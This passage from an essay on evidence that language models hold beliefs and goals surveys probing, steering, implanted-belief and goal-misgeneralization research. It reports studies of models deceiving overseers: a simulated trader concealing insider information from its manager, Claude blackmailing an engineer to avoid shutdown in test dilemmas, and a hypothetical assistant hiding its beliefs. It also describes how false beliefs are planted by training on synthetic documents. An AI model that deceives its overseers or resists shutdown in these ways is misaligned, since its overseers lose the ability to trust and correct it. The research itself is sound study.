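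4. Use. The model relies on the tags when it produces its output.

Accuracy and use correspond to two of Harding's conditions for representation. Her third condition, that the state can be wrong, is met automatically because a model can tag a false claim as true.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it has found a model's beliefs. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, and most settled truths are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so the probe might be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Coherence is not enough either, because the sentences that are true in an imaginary world are also consistent with one another.

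Uniformity is a different kind of requirement, which Herrmann and Levinstein call pragmatic. They grant that a model that tracked truth differently in different domains would still have beliefs in some sense. That seems right, since we wouldn't say that a person lacked beliefs because her brain handled geography and arithmetic differently. A lack of uniformity is a bigger problem for measuring a model's beliefs than for the claim that it has any.

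Use is the hardest to test, because what someone does with a belief depends on what she wants. True beliefs help a model to inform people and also to deceive them, so the test needs a task with a clear aim. Suppose a user who wants to save money asks which of two similar record players to buy, one for $50 and one for $75. A researcher shifts the model's activations for "75 is bigger than 50" toward those for false statements, and the model switches to recommending the $75 player. That would be evidence of use, and the model would not need to want anything, because the user supplied the aim. Someone who thinks models have beliefs but not goals needs tests of this kind.

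### The search for a truth direction

The first probes for truth did badly on negated statements. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and reported good accuracy on subjects the probes had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). One probe classified 83% of a set of scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of negated versions such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Training new probes on the original statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53%.

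Later work suggests an explanation. Friedman and Duede describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that models have two relevant directions. One separates true statements from false ones in general. The other is sensitive to polarity, meaning that it reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" has no way to tell the two apart, and may read their sum. To see what goes wrong, suppose the general direction contributes 1 to the sum and the polarity-sensitive direction contributes 2:

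| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe that classifies a statement as true when its sum is positive gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong. If the general direction contributed more than the other direction, the probe would get all four right.

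The balance seems to vary within a network. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts in layers 4 to 10 classified almost all negated statements backwards, while probes from the middle layers classified them well. The balance may also vary between networks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

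The most direct test of the four standards comes from Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. The heads in the title are attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on single heads and also on the main stream of activations that runs through the layers. They got these results for large models:

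| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong: the activations separate true statements from false ones. |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changes what the model does. |
| Coherence | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data find directions that work across subjects. |

The results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, including a minimal functionalism that requires only that a state play a fairly simple role. Coherence is the weak point, and it matters more than uniformity because tags that often contradict one another would not amount to a view of the world. The uniformity result also depends on the varied training data. Training on many subjects pushes a probe towards whatever they share. The result therefore shows that a common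 direction exists, but not that it is more important in the model than directions that work for only one subject.

### Paris or New York?

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) followed two competing answers while a model reasoned, whereas a truth direction concerns claims in general. For example, they told a model that, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York, and then asked it for the capital of France. The model wrote out some reasoning and then gave a final answer.

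To measure how strongly each answer figured in the model's activations, they copied the activations from one point in its reasoning into a separate run of the same model. There they replaced the activations for "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to talk about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. A belief's dominance is the share of points at which it is present, and subtracting New York's dominance from that of Paris gives a score between 1 and −1. These are the median scores for two models:

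| What the model read before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city." | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital is New York, according to an anonymous Reddit post. | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The capital is New York, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica. | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The capital is New York, and the user's word is authoritative. | −0.49 | 0.12 |

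Mentioning New York had a much smaller effect than asserting that it was the capital, and a reliable source had more effect than an unreliable one. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added them repeatedly during its reasoning. This shifted the model's relative preference towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they amplified, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted even if the model's answer stayed the same, though some answers did change. Adding noise or unrelated activations had no similar effect.

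The experiment is good evidence that these states guide what the model says, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. Telling a model to defer to the user gives it little reason to think that New York is the capital of France, yet it moved the score further than citing an encyclopaedia did (last row of the table). A person who agreed to play along would also have New York in mind, without believing that it is the capital.

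### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can make a model say something false and then test how far the change goes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights (as in ROME), and further training on synthetic documents. For the third method, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as true, then trained Llama on these along with ordinary web text.

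They then tested what they call the depth of the belief. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates what a bakery spends on maintenance. It should also keep the belief when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer with what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued with it for four turns.

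Editing the weights worked poorly throughout, often teaching the model one consequence of a claim but not the others. Prompted models used the false claims in their tasks, but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on the documents used the claims and kept them under pressure, except for some of the most absurd ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

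A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the false claims as true, both in the prompted models and in those trained on documents. For the prompted models, this conflicts with the challenges, which suggested little belief. A sensible believer would also give up a false claim when someone argues against it, so the debates don't prove that the prompted models never believed the claims. But the models trained on documents were far less likely to give up the claims in response to similar arguments.

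Slocum and colleagues also ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, and checked each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training. The model does not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes caught. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than normal web pages do, and the probes seem to have detected how unusual the claims sounded.

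### A model playing Darwin

Role-play separates what a model says from what it might believe even more sharply. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made models speak as historical figures and asked whether the models took on their views. For each of 15 characters they wrote sets of 120 statements, sorted by whether the statement is true and whether the character would have agreed. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

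| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The ether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift. |

If playing Darwin changes what the model takes to be true, a truth probe's score for the false statement about the ether should move towards true, while its score for the false statement that the Sun orbits the Earth should not.

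The methods for creating the characters ranged from a simple prompt to further training. In the lighter kind of training, the model learned from 300 answers in the character's voice. In the deeper kind, called Open Character Training, it learned from a written account of the character's outlook and then from descriptions of itself as the character. Models with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general, served as a comparison. These models were given different false claims, including excuses for historical atrocities.

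The probe's scale runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. A rise of 0.05 therefore covers a twentieth of the distance. The researchers also had each model assert a false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it defended the claim. A further question tested whether it would reason from the claim. For Llama 3.3 70B the results were:

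| Training | Rise on the truth probe | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (atrocity-related claims) | 56% | 82% |

After the lighter training, the model spoke fluently as Darwin and asserted that the ether fills all of space. When challenged, it said, still in character, that it was no physicist and should not have been so certain. Models trained this way defended true statements from their characters' eras 65% of the time, so they did not back down from everything. The model seems to play Darwin without believing what he believed.

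The deeper training is harder to interpret. It made models defend their claims as often as the misaligned models did, but their probe scores rose less than half as much. It also changed the truth direction, so probes trained before and after it often disagreed. According to a probe trained afterwards, the models had become less confident in modern truths that their characters would have rejected, but according to the original probe they had not. The models also denied these truths far more often than the original model did, which fits the new probe's result.

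The two kinds of evidence agreed only weakly across individual statements. The trained characters defended about 7% of the statements that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

Slocum and colleagues wrote prompts meant to convince a model that a claim was true, and these prompts changed the output of a standard probe. In contrast, a prompt to play Darwin changed the models' representation of truth very little. One would expect this difference if the probes measure something like belief, because persuasion should change beliefs more than role-play does. The comparison is rough, since the probes and the statements differed.

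### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, approached belief entirely through behaviour. They asked whether a single number, standing for how confident a model is that something is true, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each:

- a patient's medical profile, where the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease;
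- part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one;
- a description of a social science experiment, where the unknown was which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

Each of nine models answered 16 prompts about every case, for a total of 24,000 answers per model. For three of the prompts, the model estimated how likely the unknown was, as a number, as a range, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". For the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

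Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model answers yes to decision prompt j is then

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the prompt and are the same for all 500 cases, while z belongs to the case and is the same for all 16 prompts. βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when

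logit(z) = −αⱼ / βⱼ

and the value of z at that point is the model's decision threshold for the prompt.

Suppose a screening prompt has β = 3 and α = 4.16, which puts the threshold at 20% confidence. A model that is 10% confident that a patient has the disease recommends screening about 8% of the time. At 20% confidence it does so half the time, and at 30% about 83% of the time. A larger β would make this rise steeper.

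The equation alone doesn't fix the scale of z, because one could stretch z and adjust the other numbers to match. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the numerical probabilities in the model's statements average out to z.

They fitted the equation on some cases and tested it on others. In each test case they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance. If the model chose to screen one patient and not another, a concordant prediction gives the first patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The strongest models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions depended only weakly on z.

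Three further results make this finding harder to dismiss. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions, and neither did replacing the equation with a more flexible curve. For the strongest models, the method also worked on a kind of case and a style of prompt that were not used in the fitting. Once z was known, these models' decisions contained little further information about the truth, such as which patients had kidney disease. If they had contained more, the models would have been acting on information that their supposed beliefs did not include.

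A conventional risk calculator connected to a set of rules could also produce answers that depend on one number. Wilder grants that predictability is not enough for belief, and requires behaviour to be predictable in the way a roughly rational agent's would be. The model's success on new kinds of case is the better reply, because a calculator for kidney disease cannot handle cases about werewolves. An interpretationist might then say that the model has beliefs about many subjects, while the calculator has at most one belief about each patient.

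### Separating belief from preference

Choices alone cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its desires, as the umbrella example showed. Smolin and Wilder get around part of this problem by telling the model what to care about. Twelve of their decision prompts come in matched sets of three. One prompt gives a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%". Another offers a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The third says that missing a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who is indifferent to risk should take the bet when

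z × r > (1 − z) × 1

which means that

z > 1 / (r + 1)

The same formula applies to the third prompt. With r = 4, all three prompts call for a yes when z is above 20%.

The model's choices reveal its beliefs if it adopts the stated payoffs, but it might not. Suppose one model assigns a 1/3 probability to a patient having a disease and values points equally whether or not the patient is ill. Another assigns a probability of 1/5 but values points twice as much if the patient is ill. If a bet loses 1 point when the patient is healthy, both models will accept it if it gains more than 2 points when the patient is ill and decline it if it gains less, so bets of this kind can't distinguish them. An instruction to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 25% does distinguish them, because it doesn't involve points and only the first model would screen the patient.

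So it matters that the strongest models had nearly the same thresholds however the researchers put the problem, and that these were close to the thresholds in the instructions. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be dislike of risk, which is a preference rather than a belief. A sceptic could still defend the second description by supposing that the model also misuses the word "probability" in exactly the way needed to hide its odd preferences, but that seems a worse explanation than the simple one.

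Someone who thinks models have beliefs but not goals can use this result, because the instructions supply the payoffs. She has to assume only that the model follows the instructions, not that it wants sick patients to be screened. However, the design covers single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so it provides little evidence about the beliefs a model would bring to a long task.

Some of these beliefs seem to form while the model is reasoning. In a separate test of two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. This means that z need not describe anything the model believed before someone asked, though people also make up their minds as they think.

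### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede think probes are too coarse to distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it, which means relying on it without believing it. What a person accepts also guides her actions, covers many subjects and is fairly consistent, so acceptance could do well on the standards for a belief. A probe learns from examples marked true or false, and nobody has examples marked "believed" and "merely accepted".

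The objection applies to several of the experiments. New York became more dominant when a user's word was authoritative, as it would if the models had accepted it for the sake of the conversation. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model acted as if it believed the claim only when its prompt said it was Qwen3. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures of belief cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, since a model might refuse to role-play those.

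Friedman and Duede propose a test that varies the evidence, which should change a belief, separately from the stakes, which should not. Smolin and Wilder have already done something close to the second half of this test. They kept the patient's profile the same but made a missed diagnosis 19 times as bad as an unnecessary screening, instead of twice as bad. If the strongest models had judged the disease more likely when missing it was worse, their thresholds would have drifted away from the instructed ones. The thresholds mostly did not drift, which is what one would expect if the models had beliefs about the disease.

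The next step would be to repeat this with a probe that measures how strongly a model represents "this patient has kidney disease" as true, first with each set of costs and then with a new test result added to the profile. If the probe is measuring a belief, the reading should change with the test result but not with the costs. Researchers could then raise the reading and see whether all 13 decisions shift together, each around its own threshold.

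Variation between contexts would still need careful interpretation. Friedman and Duede mention the view that a person's beliefs are fragmented, with different situations bringing out different fragments. The model that used the inverse cube law in calculations and rejected it in a text might have had two conflicting beliefs about gravity, or might have believed one law and only acted as if the other were true. Giving the model evidence against the inverse cube law in one setting and checking whether its answers changed in the other would help show how far its answers in the two settings were connected.

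### When behaviour and internal states disagree

Interpretationists can count Smolin and Wilder's result as evidence of belief without knowing anything more, because on their view a belief is whatever makes sense of behaviour this well. Representationalists need more evidence, because the number z is an estimate based on answers, and every prompt asked the model to reason first. The model might have worked out a new probability in writing each time without storing one anywhere. The steering experiments give representationalists better evidence, since changing an internal state changed what the model did next. Their best evidence for a particular belief comes from a plausible claim implanted with documents. The model used the claim widely, defended it, and represented it in a way that even probes designed to detect it could not distinguish from the truth.

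Interpretationists and representationalists treat the less plausible implanted claims differently. If a model uses and defends such a claim exactly as it does its other beliefs, but a specially trained probe can still distinguish the claim from them, an interpretationist has no reason to deny that the model believes it. A representationalist has to find out how that difference affects the model. If it only reflects that the claim sounded surprising, she can agree that the model believes it. If it would make the model drop the claim in some untested situation, both should hesitate to attribute the belief, since the interpretationist also cares about what the model would do.

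Disagreement is most serious when a model hides what it believes. Suppose the taxi assistant believes that the flight leaves at six, but makes every answer, bet and booking fit a nine o'clock departure. Smolin and Wilder's method would attribute to it a high degree of belief that the flight leaves at nine. A truth probe might reveal that the assistant represents six as the correct time, unless the training that taught it to deceive also changed its truth direction, as Open Character Training did. To guard against that, researchers would have to retrain the probe on the deceptive model, using statements the model had no reason to lie about.

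## Evidence that models have goals

A model that hides what it believes presumably has a reason to, so anyone who suspects the taxi assistant of deception has to ask what it wants as well as what it believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that it is much harder to find out what a language model wants than what an animal wants. In their view, knowing two of a subject's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer guess the third. Biologists usually have a fair idea of what an animal wants, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what animals do, so they can infer what it believes from how it acts.

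Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out and plays. It clearly wants to play, but it is unclear what it believes. It may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit.

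A language model's goals and beliefs are both in doubt. One could propose that every model wants to reduce the errors that training penalises. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

The umbrella example showed that the same choices can fit many combinations of beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by telling models what to value and then estimating their beliefs. To estimate a goal, a researcher would have to do the reverse, giving the model all the relevant facts and seeing what it chooses. But models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, so the choice may show only what the model predicts the character would do.

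Conversation makes this harder still, because a chat model only produces replies. People often catch a liar when her actions contradict her words, but if a chat model answers "nine" and later "six", neither answer counts as an action that exposes a lie. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying agents, such as coding models, that take actions as well as produce replies.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

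Researchers can at least measure how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, based on Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. The score measures how much better a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

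For a single choice, the prediction is

Pr(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over all the available actions, and β stands for how reliably the system picks better actions. If β is zero, the system chooses at random, and if β is very large, it nearly always picks the best action. The researcher uses whichever β predicts the system's choices most accurately, so that a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. With n available actions, the score is then the average of

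ln Pr(chosen action) − ln(1/n)

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let getting the cheese have a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The best value of β is ln 2, because e^(ln 2) = 2 and e^(−ln 2) = 1/2, which makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese 2 / (2 + 1/2), or 80%. The average logarithm of the predictions is

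0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score zero.

A high score doesn't show that the system has a goal inside it, because the score is calculated only from the system's choices. An assistant that plans each journey and one that always books two hours ahead might make the same bookings in every case the researcher tries, and would then get the same score.

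The score also doesn't determine which goal a system has. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative. It might dislike cheese, or it might want cheese and be wrong about which side the cheese is on. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about intermediate outcomes. Suppose the assistant's bookings are connected with the user's catching her flight only through how early she reaches the airport. The assistant will then score at least as high for controlling when she arrives as for getting her on the plane, even if it cares only about getting her on the plane.

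A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If she counts the system's own actions as outcomes, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A low score can also be misleading. In a test on a small grid, an agent's score fell when they enlarged the target area, although the agent still played perfectly, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying.

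### The agent that ran past the coin

The score describes behaviour only in the sampled situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiments on behaviour outside those situations, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

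In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain a difference this small.

This looks like a competent agent with the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues use "goal" only for goal-directed behaviour, and a reductionist can describe the same agent as having a habit of moving right and several habits of dodging. Their results also suggest that the agent had no single goal. The part of the network that chose moves learned a direction as its substitute for the coin, while the part that estimated how much reward to expect learned a location.

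In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its behaviour in training had fitted "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well, just as Fodor's frog might have been aiming at flies or at black dots. So testing an agent in a new situation can sometimes show which of two goals fits its behaviour better, even when both fitted in training. It's less clear that the agent had been aiming at yellow all along, since nothing in its training required it to distinguish colour from shape.

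Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere. Fixed responses to particular positions would not have generalized this way. The agent had acquired either the goal of reaching the coin or a habit general enough to produce the same behavior.

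### Looking for the goal square

Researchers can look inside a language model while it pursues a target they chose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They showed the model the whole grid in the prompt and told it to reach a marked goal square, one move at a time.

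The model did equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start with the goal, so unlike the coin agent, it was not relying on a particular direction. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key first and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training was interfering with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

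They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A flexible probe identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly, and even on the largest grids its estimates of the goal's position were less than two squares off on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid.

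That figure needs some caution because two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lead towards the target. Even an inaccurate map would therefore make some mistakes look sensible. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the reconstructed one. This may be because the probe had to output a single square for the goal when the model's representation was blurred.

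Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, this probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would score 25% and about 0.1%. After the reasoning, the probe was better at the first move (66.5%) but worse at sequences of five or more. The activations seem to have encoded a rough route before the reasoning and mainly the next move after it.

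To test whether the model used these states, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is similar to showing it another grid, so the experiment didn't isolate a state that carries the goal. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether these states affect the model's moves.

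The probe finds the square labelled as the goal in the prompt, but a model can represent where that square is without wanting to reach it, so even a successful replacement would have left doubt about whether the model has a goal. Better evidence is that the model found a key when it needed one.

### Secret numbers and planned rhymes

In the grid experiments, the goal stayed in the prompt throughout. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could keep a target that nobody had written down. They gave a model ten numbers, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model try to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which number it had chosen.

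GPT-4o named a new number on about 43% of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on every turn. Models did better when the ten options were things such as animals, but nearly all of them still changed their answer at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model's unstated goals drift during a conversation.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that the model had no secret number to drift from. In his version, the model had to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and that state could not have recorded a different choice for each run. Yet the model's later answers were spread across all ten options. He then wrote into the model's context that its secret choice was number 8. When he asked for the choice, the model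 gave number 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared.

Shkolnikov's explanation is better than Luo and colleagues'. It also fits a result in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), where Gemini 3, when asked about its secret word, answered that the word was not written anywhere in the conversation. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) proposes storing such secrets outside the model, and points out that an assistant that says it has picked a number when it hasn't is making a false statement about itself. This is a reason to be careful with models' reports of their goals too.

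Forgetting the secret number in the game is therefore weak evidence about whether models have goals, because a model that has forgotten it may still be trying to play well. A long-standing goal would also be stored in the weights, which don't change between turns. The result is more relevant to goals that a model might form silently during a conversation. Such a goal can last only if the model can work it out again from the conversation so far or from the stored results of processing that conversation.

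A planned rhyme, such as the "rabbit" in Claude's poem about a carrot, meets this condition. Anthropic's researchers also changed the plan. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

The rhyme-planning experiment is a small version of what is needed to support the claim that a bare model has goals. The researchers found a state that represented an outcome, changed it, and saw the model reach a new outcome by different means. The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared such states with human intentions and found many similarities and some important differences. Like an intention, a planned rhyme is settled in advance and shapes the words that come before it. But the plan lasts for only one line, whereas an intention to get someone to the airport would have to persist if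 the taxi were cancelled. A model could also plan rhymes simply because poems in its training text rhyme.

### Do a model's choices fit together?

Someone with goals should have preferences that are consistent with one another. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome a single value. This worked better for more capable models.

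Consistency of this kind rarely happens by chance. If coin flips decided each preference among three outcomes, the preferences would form a circle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and coin flips would put all ten in a consistent order with probability 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. So if a model's answers are largely consistent, something other than chance must explain it.

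Critics found that models' answers about their preferences changed with the wording of the question. If a model prefers punctuality to saving money only when the question mentions punctuality first, its answer reflects the wording as much as any preference. Averaging over several wordings can still produce a consistent set of values, but those values might not predict what the model does under any one wording.

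Even stable answers could come from beliefs instead of desires. A model that had learned which outcomes people consider better could rank them consistently without wanting any of them, just as a wine critic can rank wines she doesn't want to drink. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to see whether the ranking guides the model's actions when nobody asks about it.

Shkolnikov came closer to this with a simulated stock trader. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played Alpha, an automated trader that has acted on an insider tip and must tell a manager, Amy, whether it received any non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer, "No". Both favoured it more when Amy did not already know about the tip. The difference was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he phrased the question positively, but only 8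 points and 1 point when he phrased it negatively.

He then gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. If the model were pursuing that objective, it should conceal the tip more when concealment protected the profits and less when concealment forfeited them. These are the changes he found with positively phrased questions:

| Model | Change in concealment when it protects profits | Change in concealment when it forfeits profits |
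|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +12 points | +3 points |
| Qwen | +9 points | +4 points |

Both figures in the last column should have been negative. The objective seems to have made the model act more like a shady trader, whether or not that served the trader's stated aim. This supports the view that models learn roles and habits. However, the effect was smaller when concealment was costly, so the payoff may have mattered too.

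However, Shkolnikov's checks also suggested that the models had not properly registered the payoffs in these conditions. A trader who wanted profits but did not realise that concealment would cost money would behave in the same way. So even though the researcher supplied the goal, uncertainty about the models' beliefs again makes it hard to tell whether they were pursuing it.

He also tested the models with an objective and a reason to hide the tip, both with and without explicit instructions on how to hide it. The instructions increased concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This shows that giving the models a goal was far from equivalent to giving them the plan, though it doesn't show that they can't work out a deceptive plan for themselves.

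### Changing a goal through training

Training can test whether a model has a goal without first finding that goal inside the network. Suppose developers train the taxi assistant to put low cost ahead of punctuality, using only examples of taxi bookings. If a single goal guides all its travel arrangements, it should also start choosing cheaper but slower trains and flights. If it has a separate habit for each kind of booking, only its taxi bookings should change. Goal reductionists, who think that goals are just summaries of such habits, have more reason to expect the second result.

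Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, carried out experiments much like this at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Then they trained copies of it on different examples of good behaviour:

| Training examples | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model declines to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. | 15% |
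| The model declines in very similar dilemmas and reasons about its values. | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. They were also by far the smallest set, with 3 million tokens compared with 85 million for the largest. The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

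Goal realists can point to the advice examples. Training on one kind of situation changed what the model did in a very different kind, as we would expect if the training had altered something that guides behavior in both. They can also point to the examples based on similar dilemmas. The model made the same decision in all of them, but the ones that gave reasons worked much better. Similarly, a person who learns why blackmail is wrong behaves better in more situations than one who has only learned not to blackmail engineers.

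The other half of the results supports reductionism. Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in one kind of dilemma did little to improve behaviour elsewhere, as reductionists would expect if models learn separate habits. They can explain the success of the advice examples by saying that reasoning about ethics is itself a habit, one that many situations can trigger. The most important step in preparing those examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

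OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports negative results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and trained copies of it on 230,000 documents about AI systems facing a choice. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other. They then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, to solve mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

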